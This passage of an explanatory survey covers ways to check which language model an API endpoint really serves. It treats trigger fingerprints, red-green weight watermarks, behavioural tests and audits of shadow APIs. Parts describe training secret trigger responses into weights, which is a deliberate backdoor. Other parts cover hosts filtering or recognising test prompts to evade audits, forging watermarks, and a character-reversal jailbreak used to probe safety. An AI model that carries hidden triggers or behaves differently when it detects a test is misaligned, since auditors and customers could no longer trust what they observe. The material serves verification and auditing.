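A trigger mark is tied to the weights instead. The developer fine-tunes the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt, and later sends that prompt to a suspicious endpoint. Developers usually do this to catch a company that is serving an open-weight model in breach of its licence.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions. One, *Instructional Fingerprinting*, uses eight prompts and one response, all random strings, and counts a single correct response as a match. An unrelated model is extremely unlikely to produce that response by accident. But the strings look odd, and GPT-5-mini flagged them when prompted to pick out suspicious prompts and responses. A dishonest host could filter them out in the same way.

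*Scalable Fingerprinting* is harder to spot because it uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly unexpected answers. For example, the model is trained to answer "Deutsch" when asked for Germany's official language. The verifier checks whether a model gives more of the trained answers than chance would explain. GPT-5-mini didn't identify any of these questions as a test.

In both versions, the verifier looks for exact responses, which a host can disrupt unintentionally. Gloaguen and colleagues added a short system prompt telling Llama-3.1-8B to acknowledge the user's question before answering it. The prompt reduced *Scalable Fingerprinting*'s successes from five out of five trials to none. *Instructional Fingerprinting* still worked on that model, but a prompt asking the model to advertise the host's name defeated it on a smaller Llama. A failed trigger test is therefore poor evidence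 that the host has substituted another model, since many honest hosts add system prompts.

### Training the red-green pattern into the weights

Gloaguen and colleagues proposed a weight watermark to avoid this dependence on exact responses. They trained a model to produce the red-green pattern by itself, but only in one domain, such as French. The method is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the original model with a red-green sampler attached:

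1. The developer makes a copy of the model to train, and freezes the original.
2. On French text, the frozen model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the red-green rule boosts the green ones. Training pushes the copy towards these boosted probabilities.
3. On other text, training penalises the copy for giving any token a higher probability than the original model did. This keeps the pattern out of English, for example.

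The pattern has to be simple enough for the model to learn. In the French experiments, each green list depends only on the key and the single preceding token, so the model in effect learns which words to favour after each word. Once it has learned this, it will produce the watermark on any ordinary serving software, whether or not the host knows about it.

The verifier sends 1,000 French prompts, limits each answer to 200 tokens, pools the answers, removes repeated sequences and computes a single z. Pooling lets the verifier detect a signal that is very weak in each answer. If the green share exceeds γ by an amount d, z equals d√(L / (γ(1 − γ))), so it grows with the square root of the number of tokens, L. A rise from 25% to 26% green would be undetectable in one answer but gives z = 4 over 30,000 tokens.

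A high z is evidence that the endpoint runs either the marked checkpoint or a model that inherited the pattern from it, but it doesn't show which. Gloaguen and colleagues designed the mark to survive quantization and further training. This helps with enforcing a licence, but a customer who paid for the original could get an altered copy that also passes. The developer has to add the mark before releasing the weights, so the method doesn't help with unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

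### What the French watermark cost

Gloaguen and colleagues reported that with the French watermark, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a French benchmark fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. But they acknowledged that the watermark distorts the model's French and might make it worse for some users.

Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* that the damage was much greater than the benchmark suggested. They reproduced the setup, including its strong bonus of δ = 4, and asked the model to write French responses to 500 creative-writing prompts. GPT-5 graded the language from 1 to 10, considering grammar, fluency, coherence and vocabulary. They also used Qwen-2.5-32B to measure the text's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model found each token about as surprising, on average, as a random pick from 10 equally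 likely tokens. Lower perplexity is usually better.

| Measure | Original model | With the French watermark |
|---|---|---|
| French benchmark accuracy | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 4.63 | 28.27 |
| GPT-5's quality score | 7.76 | 3.73 |

GPT-5's rating of the model's French fell from good to poor. The benchmark missed most of this decline because it includes tasks such as multiple choice, where the model can pick the right answer even if it writes badly. In a story, many next words are plausible, so the watermark has far more chances to push the model towards a strange one.

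Hwang and colleagues also found that the earlier evaluation had mistakenly reported mean token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, as perplexity. In their reproduction, entropy rose only from 2.15 to 3.08, which looks much less alarming than a sixfold rise in perplexity.

A smaller bonus did less damage but made the mark harder to detect. With δ = 2, perplexity was still more than double the original model's. With δ = 1, the mark fell below the detection threshold in the hardest of the tests, which included changes a host might make to the model.

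### Boosting only the near-ties

Hwang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from borrowing a watermark designed for single texts. That watermark must be detectable in one short answer, so it boosts every green token, including ones that make little sense in context. A verifier who can pool 1,000 answers needs much less signal from each, and can therefore use a watermark that boosts only green tokens the model was already close to choosing.

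Their remedy, called near-tie restriction, adds δ to a green token only if its logit is within a threshold τ of the highest logit. They set τ by measuring the gap between the two highest logits across the French training text. One of the best settings uses the median gap as τ.

The mathematics shows why the choice of tokens matters. Suppose the boosted tokens had a total probability of m before the boost, and all the green tokens together had a total of g. After the boost, the probability of drawing a green token is

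(g + (e^δ − 1)m) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)m)

The strength of the verifier's evidence depends on the total probability m that the boosted tokens had, not on which tokens they were. Of two sets with the same m, boosting the more plausible one therefore does less harm to the text without weakening the evidence. Hwang and colleagues compared boosting near-ties with boosting randomly chosen green tokens of the same total probability. At the median setting, boosting the random tokens raised perplexity by 25%, compared with 4% for the near-ties.

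They then compared the watermarks on Llama-3.1-8B without any further changes to the model:

| Watermark | z from 1,000 answers | Perplexity relative to the original | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 7.51 |
| Standard, δ = 4 | 102.39 | 6.09 | 3.52 |
| Standard, δ = 2 | 31.11 | 2.16 | 6.40 |
| Near-tie, δ = 4 | 31.77 | 1.04 | 7.40 |

The near-tie version is about as easy to detect as the standard one with δ = 2, but its French is almost as good as the original model's. Part of the improvement in detection comes from a detector that ignores positions where the top two tokens were far apart, but the near-tie version still did better when Hwang and colleagues used the standard detector for both.

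A drawback of the remedy is that it makes the model's choices slightly more predictable, which lowers perplexity. On two smaller models, perplexity fell below that of the unmarked originals, though the watermark presumably didn't improve their French. The quality scores are reassuring, but they come from GPT-5, and a test with French readers would be more convincing. At the sparsest settings, the watermark also can't be detected in a single answer of 256 tokens, so it can identify a model behind an endpoint but not the source of a single paragraph.

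### Who can verify a watermark

Only someone with the key or access to a detector can check for a watermark. Near-tie detection also needs the original model, to work out which positions to count. Publishing the key would let everyone check but would also make the watermark easier to remove or imitate, so developers have good reason to keep the key secret.

Anthropic's detector for Claude's text watermark is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations can apply for access, as can selected businesses that have to check their own Claude outputs under the AI Act. Ordinary customers can't use it to check whether a reseller is serving Claude. Even a customer with access would have to trust Anthropic's detector, although that may be reasonable when the reseller is the suspect.

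A positive result needs interpretation too. Anthropic warns that its watermark can appear in text that Claude only translated or heavily edited. An endpoint could also produce marked text if Claude rewrote another model's draft. A student model may pick up a watermark from its teacher's outputs.

### What a missing watermark shows

A missing watermark shows very little about where a single text came from. The text may be too short or too predictable for a watermark to be detected, or somebody may have rewritten it. It may also come from a model that had no watermark at the time. Six of the older Claude models on Anthropic's list may not mark text reliably when a user changes certain sampling settings, including temperature.

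A verifier who controls the prompts can learn more from a missing mark. If the near-tie model normally gives a z of about 32 over 1,000 French answers and an endpoint gives a z near zero, chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the endpoint isn't serving the marked model, or somebody has changed the model or its outputs enough to hide the pattern. The verifier can't tell which from z alone, so the result is worth asking the host about but doesn't prove that the host substituted an unrelated model.

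### Forgery and removal

Liu and colleagues say identity methods should be tested against attacks including forgery and removal. Anthropic acknowledges that completely rewriting a text removes Claude's watermark. A weight watermark lasts longer because every new answer carries more of it, but it relies on secrecy. If a host learned that French was the marked domain, it could treat French prompts differently.

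Forgery is a particular problem for ownership claims, because someone could train their own watermark into a model they didn't build and present the result as proof that the model is theirs. Gloaguen and colleagues accept this risk, and say that a court would normally want other evidence, such as training records, computing logs or electricity bills. It would also help if the real developer had recorded a signed hash of the model file in a public log before releasing it. The log would show that the original file existed before the forger's version, and the original wouldn't contain the forger's watermark.

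## Behavioural tests

A verifier can also send chosen prompts to the endpoint and compare the answers with a reference. This works on unwatermarked models, needs no cooperation from the provider, and usually requires only text. Tests range from a single question to statistical comparisons of hundreds of answers, and they differ mainly in how small a change they can detect.

### Asking the model its name

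The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but models often get this wrong. Of the 41 models that *Just Ask* (2026) examined, 11 claimed to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misstated their origin mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, attribute such errors mainly to training on text that other companies' models had written. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4.

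Even when a model identifies itself correctly, its answer tends to be too vague to verify which version is deployed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials but never their exact model name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* asked four models and their 8-bit copies about themselves, 500 times each, and they named only families and developers. When asked directly for their number of parameters or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A customer who paid for a 70-billion-parameter Llama could not detect an 8-billion-parameter substitute from the answer "Llama".

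The host can also control which name a model gives. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models generally claimed to be Meta's LLaMA when a system prompt told them they were, although a few replies contradicted the prompt. A correct name is therefore little evidence that the genuine model is deployed, and a wrong name is evidence of substitution only if the genuine model reliably identifies itself correctly.

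### Recognising a model's style

Models also differ in how they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer hardly reduced the accuracy, so much of the signal must come from which words a model uses.

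The classifier did much worse on closely related models. Its accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit quantized copies, using four text-analysis models and two 8-bit formats. All 32 accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing, ranging from 48.7% to 51.7%.

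These copies are also hard to distinguish from the original by their benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. Some customers might be happy with a copy that good, but they would probably expect to pay less for it.

### LLMmap's engineered queries

Style classifiers take whatever text they are given. LLMmap, a tool built by Pasquini and colleagues, needs only eight answers because it chooses the questions. A good question draws very different answers from different models, but similar answers from any one model under different system prompts and sampling settings.

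Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate prompts and searched for the combination that worked best. Questions about the model's training were useful because models make up distinctive answers, and harmful requests were useful because each model refuses in its own way. Sentences that mix several languages also helped, as did asking who created the model, since a wrong answer can be as distinctive as a right one.

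LLMmap uses a small neural network trained to recognise 42 models from their answers. Each model ran in 75 simulated applications, with varying system prompts, sampling settings and additions such as retrieved documents. The test applications used different prompts and settings from the training ones, which makes the result more convincing. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three. A second version stores fingerprints in a database, so users can add a model without retraining the network. This version identified 81.2% of models that were not used in training.

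Close relatives were again a problem. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a fine-tuned descendant. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to find the parents of 22 derived models, it ranked the right parent first for only five. LLMmap wasn't designed for quite this task, but the result suggests that it is better at identifying a model from a list than at detecting that one has been altered.

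### Model equality testing

A verifier who already has a model name to check can compare the endpoint with a local copy of that model instead of searching a list. Checking for identical text is unreliable, even with random sampling turned off. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tried this with two models and 100 questions, and the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched the local ones. This is probably because graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order and hosts run different software. The verifier therefore has to compare output distributions.

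Model equality testing, from Gao and colleagues, does this with a quantity called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It starts with a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Let y and y′ be two answers from the reference, and z and z′ two answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. Then, averaging over answers and prompts (E stands for the average),

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

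If both sources have the same distribution, a reference answer is on average as similar to an endpoint answer as to another reference answer, so the terms cancel. If the distributions differ in a way the kernel can detect, answers from the same source are on average more similar than answers from different sources, and the MMD is positive.

The *Hamming kernel* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels that can in principle detect any difference, such as one that counts all shared substrings, but the Hamming kernel needed the fewest answers.

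Two small samples from the same model will rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, so the verifier has to know how large a value chance could produce. A *permutation test* answers this in four steps:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference answers and the endpoint's answers.
2. Pool the answers, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups.
3. Compute the MMD between these groups, and repeat the shuffle many times, typically 500 or 1,000.
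4. Find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, so the p-value will be below 0.05 only about 5% of the time. A verifier who flags a mismatch at that threshold therefore has a false-positive rate of about 5%.

The test's *power* is the chance that it raises an alarm when the distributions differ. The median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported came from comparing tokens, but many endpoints return only decoded text, which the verifier must compare character by character. In that setting, the test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B every time, a watermarked copy 32% of the time and an 8-bit copy 7% of the time. It detected a swap to another model family every time and a swap to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 75% of the time.

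*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports similar trouble detecting 8-bit copies of smaller models. Power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when every answer came from the copy. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy. A test with 5% power is no better at detecting the copy than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

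The Hamming kernel also can't distinguish some different models, however many answers are sampled. Suppose one model outputs "hot day" or "cold night" with equal probability, and another outputs "hot night" or "cold day" with equal probability. The two models never give the same answer, but they use the same words equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero. Real substitutes are unlikely to match in this way, but as Gao and colleagues point out, an MMD of zero doesn't prove that two distributions are equal.

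### The rank-based uniformity test

Equality testing usually sends the same prompt several times, which costs money and looks odd to the host. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved the repetition to the verifier's own machine:

1. Send the endpoint a prompt taken from real user conversations, and keep its one answer.
2. Generate 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the claimed model.
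3. Score all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, the local model ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear, so a predictable answer scores low.
4. Find the share of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If 30 of the 100 do, the result is 0.30.
5. Repeat for 100 prompts, and check whether the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

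If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall at any position among the other draws. The verifier measures departures from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted results and evenly spaced values.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, the rank test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test's was between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test was reliable on 8-bit copies, where the rank test averaged only 0.05 to 0.13 and the MMD test was slightly better on two of the three models. The rank test reached about 0.9 when the host had secretly added a system prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards.

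Formatting affected the rank test less than the MMD test. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place, and the MMD test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank test flagged it 19% of the time without this correction.

### Allowing for honest differences

The equality and rank tests compare an endpoint with one reference set-up, but honest hosts choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties. A verifier who accepts all these choices must set the alarm threshold high enough to accommodate them all. *API-TAIL* (2026) did this with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each experiment. At those thresholds, its adapted versions of the two tests had no power to detect a host that substituted 10% of 200 short answers.

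*API-TAIL* proposes a test that allows for such choices. It relies on the idea that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while occasional substitution leaves a few odd ones. The verifier runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and computes

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where the sums run over the answer's tokens. Here s is a token's surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance. The verifier then finds the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, which absorbs much of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still have a z above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest configurations would produce.

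On 26 honest endpoints, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. Under hosts' default settings, the test detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when the answers came from one host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. How a host serves the substitute can apparently matter as much as which model it is.

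### Tests for closed models

The rank test and *API-TAIL* both need the weights, so outsiders can't use them on Claude or GPT. For closed models the reference has to be an endpoint the verifier trusts, usually the developer's own.

In Bruckner's test, the verifier asks for a random number, a favourite colour, a city or the result of a coin flip, and limits the reply to one word. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Ten such tasks in four languages make 40 "probe cells", each of which gives a distribution of answers.

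To compare two distributions P and Q, Bruckner uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always says "heads" and another says "heads" half the time, the divergence is about 0.31. The verifier averages this over the cells and rejects the endpoint if the average is above a threshold.

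Bruckner collected answers from 165 models for under $35 and split each model's answers into two halves. Pairs of halves from the same model represented honest endpoints, and pairs from different models represented impostors. Raising the threshold for flagging a mismatch reduces false alarms but misses more impostors. The *equal error rate*, measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, was 7.3% with all 40 cells and 10.6% with eight cells, or about 120 queries.

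These rates apply to complete swaps between different models. The impostors did not include known quantized copies, so the rates don't show how well the test would catch one. Comparing the same model across different hosts lowered the chance that an impostor would look further from the reference than an honest endpoint would, from 97.1% to 88.0%. The method also excludes models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as OpenAI's o-series, because their answers don't come directly from a single draw.

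*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge. Common facts don't distinguish models because most models know them, and very obscure facts are unsuitable because a model's answers change from one attempt to the next. The test uses questions between these extremes, which the reference model answers consistently, though sometimes wrongly, and which other models may answer differently. The verifier counts how many of the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's stored answers, then tests whether there are more mismatches than the reference model's own inconsistency would explain. In one experiment, reference models repeated their stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

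The test caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But 16 is a small sample, and a test with a true false-positive rate of 17% would still raise no false alarms in that many comparisons one time in twenty. Fang and colleagues also had no false alarms in 30 trials with altered system prompts, settings and other deployment conditions, which is more reassuring. An audit of an endpoint claiming to serve GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

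### How often an alarm is right

A 7.3% error rate may sound as though 92.7% of alarms are correct, but that depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints, or 5%, serve a different model, and that a verifier tests them all with an error rate of 7.3% in both directions:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Claimed model | 69 | 881 | 950 |
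| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Only 46 of the 115 alarms (40%) are correct. Honest endpoints are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the dishonest ones flagged, even though the test catches nearly all of those. If 30% of endpoints were dishonest, as might be true among suspiciously cheap resellers, about 84% of alarms would be correct.

A second test of the flagged endpoints, with the same error rates, would raise the share of correct alarms from 40% to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. The mistakes may well be related, because an honest host with unusual settings could fail both tests. In this example, a pass is more informative than an alarm because it reduces the chance of substitution from 5% to about 0.4%, but this holds only for the kind of substitution to which the 7.3% error rate applies.

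### Why coding agents need different tests

A coding agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The harness adds its own instructions and feeds back the results, so the model's text may look quite different from its chat answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, ran existing tests on 24 models inside three harnesses. LLMmap identified the right model only 45% to 57% of the time. An equality test, which they adapted to pick the closest of the 24, was right 67% to 81% of the time.

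A harness also gives the verifier something new to measure, namely what the model does. The method that Wang and colleagues propose, LIDAR, sets three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- *VERIFY* asks the agent to fix a function that mishandles strings made up only of spaces. One version leaves it to the agent whether to check the result, while the other tells it to run the tests and report what happened.
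- *RECOVER* asks the agent to run the tests and then fix a function that checks for even numbers. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- *RESOLVE* asks the agent to make a function convert usernames to lower case, among other changes. In one version, an existing test contradicts this by requiring capital letters to stay.

Models can reach the same solution by different steps. In one run of *VERIFY*, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its work after the last edit, and compares them with 15 earlier sets of runs from each known model.

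LIDAR identified the right model 91.39% to 98.89% of the time, depending on the harness. This result applies only when the model is one of the 24 registered with LIDAR, which a verifier can't assume. Wang and colleagues therefore registered only 16 models, used four others to tune a detector for unregistered models, and kept the last four for testing. LIDAR accepted and correctly identified 71% to 76% of runs by registered models and rejected 85% to 88% of runs by unregistered ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was about 80%.

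About a quarter of honest endpoints would fail a single check, so one failure is not enough to justify an accusation. The rejection rate is based on only four unregistered models. LIDAR needs separate reference runs for every harness, and Wang and colleagues did not test agents that switch models partway through a task.

### From "no difference found" to "same model"

A verifier whose test finds no difference may want to conclude that the endpoint runs the claimed model. That conclusion needs four premises:

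1. The reference really is the claimed model.
2. The test would probably have detected any substitution that matters.
3. The endpoint treats the test prompts like any other requests.
4. A model that gives the same answers with the same probabilities is the same model.

A verifier who runs published weights can confirm the reference model by checking the files' hashes. For a closed model, the reference is another endpoint, whose operator can change the model at any time. Two endpoints might therefore match even though neither is running the model named on the model card.

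A test's ability to detect a substitution depends on what the provider substituted. Several of these tests reliably catch a complete swap to another model family, so a pass is good evidence against one. Many of them detect an 8-bit copy little better than chance, so a pass is almost no evidence that the provider isn't using one. Fang and colleagues note that their verdict of "SAME" means only that the test didn't find enough discrepancies. It would help if verifiers stated what they could have detected, for example "a different model family answering at least 10% of requests". Log-probabilities can reveal smaller changes, but many hosts return few or none, and the values vary somewhat with hardware and software even when the weights are identical.

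It is harder to establish from outside that a provider treats test prompts and ordinary prompts equally. Providers may recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model, or train a cheaper model to imitate the genuine one's fingerprint. Prompts taken from ordinary conversations should be harder to spot, though Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a provider could identify theirs. A test also covers only the period in which it ran, which is a reason to repeat it.

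Even a perfect match in behaviour would show only that the deployed model has the same output distribution as the reference model, not that it is the same model. That would satisfy many customers, but not a developer enforcing a licence.

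## Audits of commercial model services

Researchers have run these tests on commercial services, many of which failed. A service may fail because the host runs a different model, but the host may also have quantized the model, changed its sampling settings, formatted prompts wrongly, reused stored answers or introduced a bug.

The most worrying results concern *shadow APIs*. (A program uses an API, or application programming interface, to send requests to a service.) *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for services that sell indirect access to proprietary models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developers don't offer access. They sell access under their own credentials and don't document where they send requests. The term excludes aggregators such as OpenRouter, which disclose their routing.

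### How the shadow APIs came to light

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, started with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The team identified shadow APIs by finding code that kept an official model name but replaced the developer's web address with another one. They then searched GitHub for the replacement addresses, collected new ones from the projects they found, and repeated the search until they found no more.

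Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which peer-reviewed venues had accepted. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed. These findings don't show that the papers' results are wrong, because Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the experiments, and a service may have been running a different model during the original experiments than during the audit.

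### The same questions, different scores

The team audited three services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that were open to the public and sold a good range of models. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They also sent the same prompts to the developers' own endpoints, and ran each experiment three times.

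The largest gap was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It scored 83.82% on Google's endpoint but an average of 36.95% on the three shadow APIs. On a legal reasoning test, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower on the shadow APIs. When the team disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters, the model's harmfulness score was 0.90 on Google's endpoint and about 0.67 on the others, so a safety researcher using a shadow API would have thought the model safer than it was.

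Yet LLMmap, the eight-question fingerprinting tool, correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. A shared fault is also possible. On MedQA, the three services agreed with Google's endpoint between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, a narrow range that suggests a common cause. They may have used the same supplier, or their software may have mishandled the same setting. Of the 17 services, 11 run on open-source relay software, mostly one program and its derivative. The audit's results don't show which explanation is correct, and a software fault wouldn't involve dishonesty.

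The results for Gemini-2.5-pro on service A are just as puzzling. LLMmap again identified the model correctly, and the equality test by Gao and colleagues detected no difference in its answers to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But the model's accuracy on AIME was 40 points lower than on Google's endpoint. The lengths of A's answers also varied much less than Google's, so something may have been cutting them short. An endpoint can therefore pass both identity tests and still give customers much worse answers.

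### What the fingerprints matched

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. For another three (12.5%), it chose the right model, but the answers were more than 25% further from the stored fingerprint than the official endpoint's were. The 11 failures were:

| Advertised model | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
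| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only four of these endpoints matched another developer's model. Four others matched a larger or newer version of the advertised model, which a service trying to save money has little reason to supply. Those matches could be errors, since LLMmap tends to confuse closely related models, or the service may have redirected an old name to a newer model. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the thinking and non-thinking options from one developer, so the mismatch in the last row could come from a setting rather than a substituted model. Customers still got worse results, since DeepSeek-Reasoner's AIME accuracy on service A fell by 39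 points.

The evidence of substitution is strongest for GPT-4o-mini on service H, which charged 9% more than OpenAI for the model. The served model's fingerprint resembled that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The equality test found differences in both mathematics and science, and accuracy on AIME fell sharply. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B itself, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, which is close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. On AIME it scored only 3.33%, compared with 14.44%. A customer who checked only the science questions could easily have missed the swap.

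LLMmap's matching of two GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B is much less convincing. GLM-4-9B is also a small open-weight model, but these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks, but that's hard to believe here, given how badly the similarly sized Qwen did. LLMmap picks the closest model on its list even if none is very close. The two endpoints were 20.88 and 23.50 from GLM's fingerprint, while OpenAI's endpoint was 13.14 from GPT-5's. The equality test also found differences on both endpoints, so they probably weren't serving GPT-5 in its normal form, but LLMmap probably misidentified the substitute.

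To measure the tests' error rates, the team built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one flag on average, so chance alone can't explain 11 flags. However, the trial didn't cover hidden prompts or faulty relay software, which the real services may have had.

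### When a mismatch becomes a deceptive claim

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between three findings:

- *Behavioural divergence* means that an endpoint's accuracy, safety, speed or test results differ from the official endpoint's. It doesn't reveal the cause.
- *Evidence consistent with substitution* requires a fingerprint that matches a specific other model.
- A *deceptive model claim* means that a service sells one model while its fingerprint matches another. The label describes this mismatch and doesn't establish that the operator meant to deceive anyone.

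Under these definitions, the MedQA collapse is only divergence, even though it probably harmed users more than some of the substitutions did.

A fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, because it compares a few answers rather than the weights. A model missing from the database may happen to resemble one that is in it, and a good imitation could match the model it imitates. A match is more persuasive when other evidence agrees, as it does for GPT-4o-mini on service H.

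"Deceptive" is therefore a strong word for what these tests can show, since a reseller may have been misled by its own supplier. The label can also be wrong because LLMmap misidentified the model. The GPT-5 endpoints are counted as deceptive because LLMmap matched them to GLM, although their mathematics scores make it very unlikely that they run GLM.

The conclusions also cover only three services, which were not equally bad. Four of the 24 endpoints, three of them from service E, raised no concerns in any of the team's checks. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that expensive services are more faithful, but an estimate from 24 endpoints and three sellers is too uncertain for that. Customers still shouldn't treat a high price as a sign of quality.

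### When hosts of the same model disagree

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights, but this doesn't show what those companies serve now. They compared each endpoint with full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model and flagged it only if it differed from both, so the test was unlikely to flag an honest host using ordinary 16-bit weights.

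All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while all of those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, but the team didn't share the work with the company before publication.) Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity could still have been using the right weights but ignoring the requested temperature, which could explain why its answers were unusually alike.

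Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect their outputs. Together said it used quantization, and it passed. Fireworks, which had one failure, said it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an earlier one. Such caching makes answers less varied even if the model is genuine.

In July 2026, Bruckner used the one-word test to compare hosts. Among 34 pairs of hosts serving nominally the same model through OpenRouter, the median distance was 0.227. For comparison, two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, and answers from different models were typically 0.463 apart.

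Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the 5th percentile of distances between different models, which marks the most similar 5% of different-model comparisons. These ten pairs therefore overlap with the range for different models but may still be closer than most of them. Bruckner overstates the result by describing them as more different than two distinct models typically are. The most extreme pair, Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail, was further apart than different models usually are, at 0.716.

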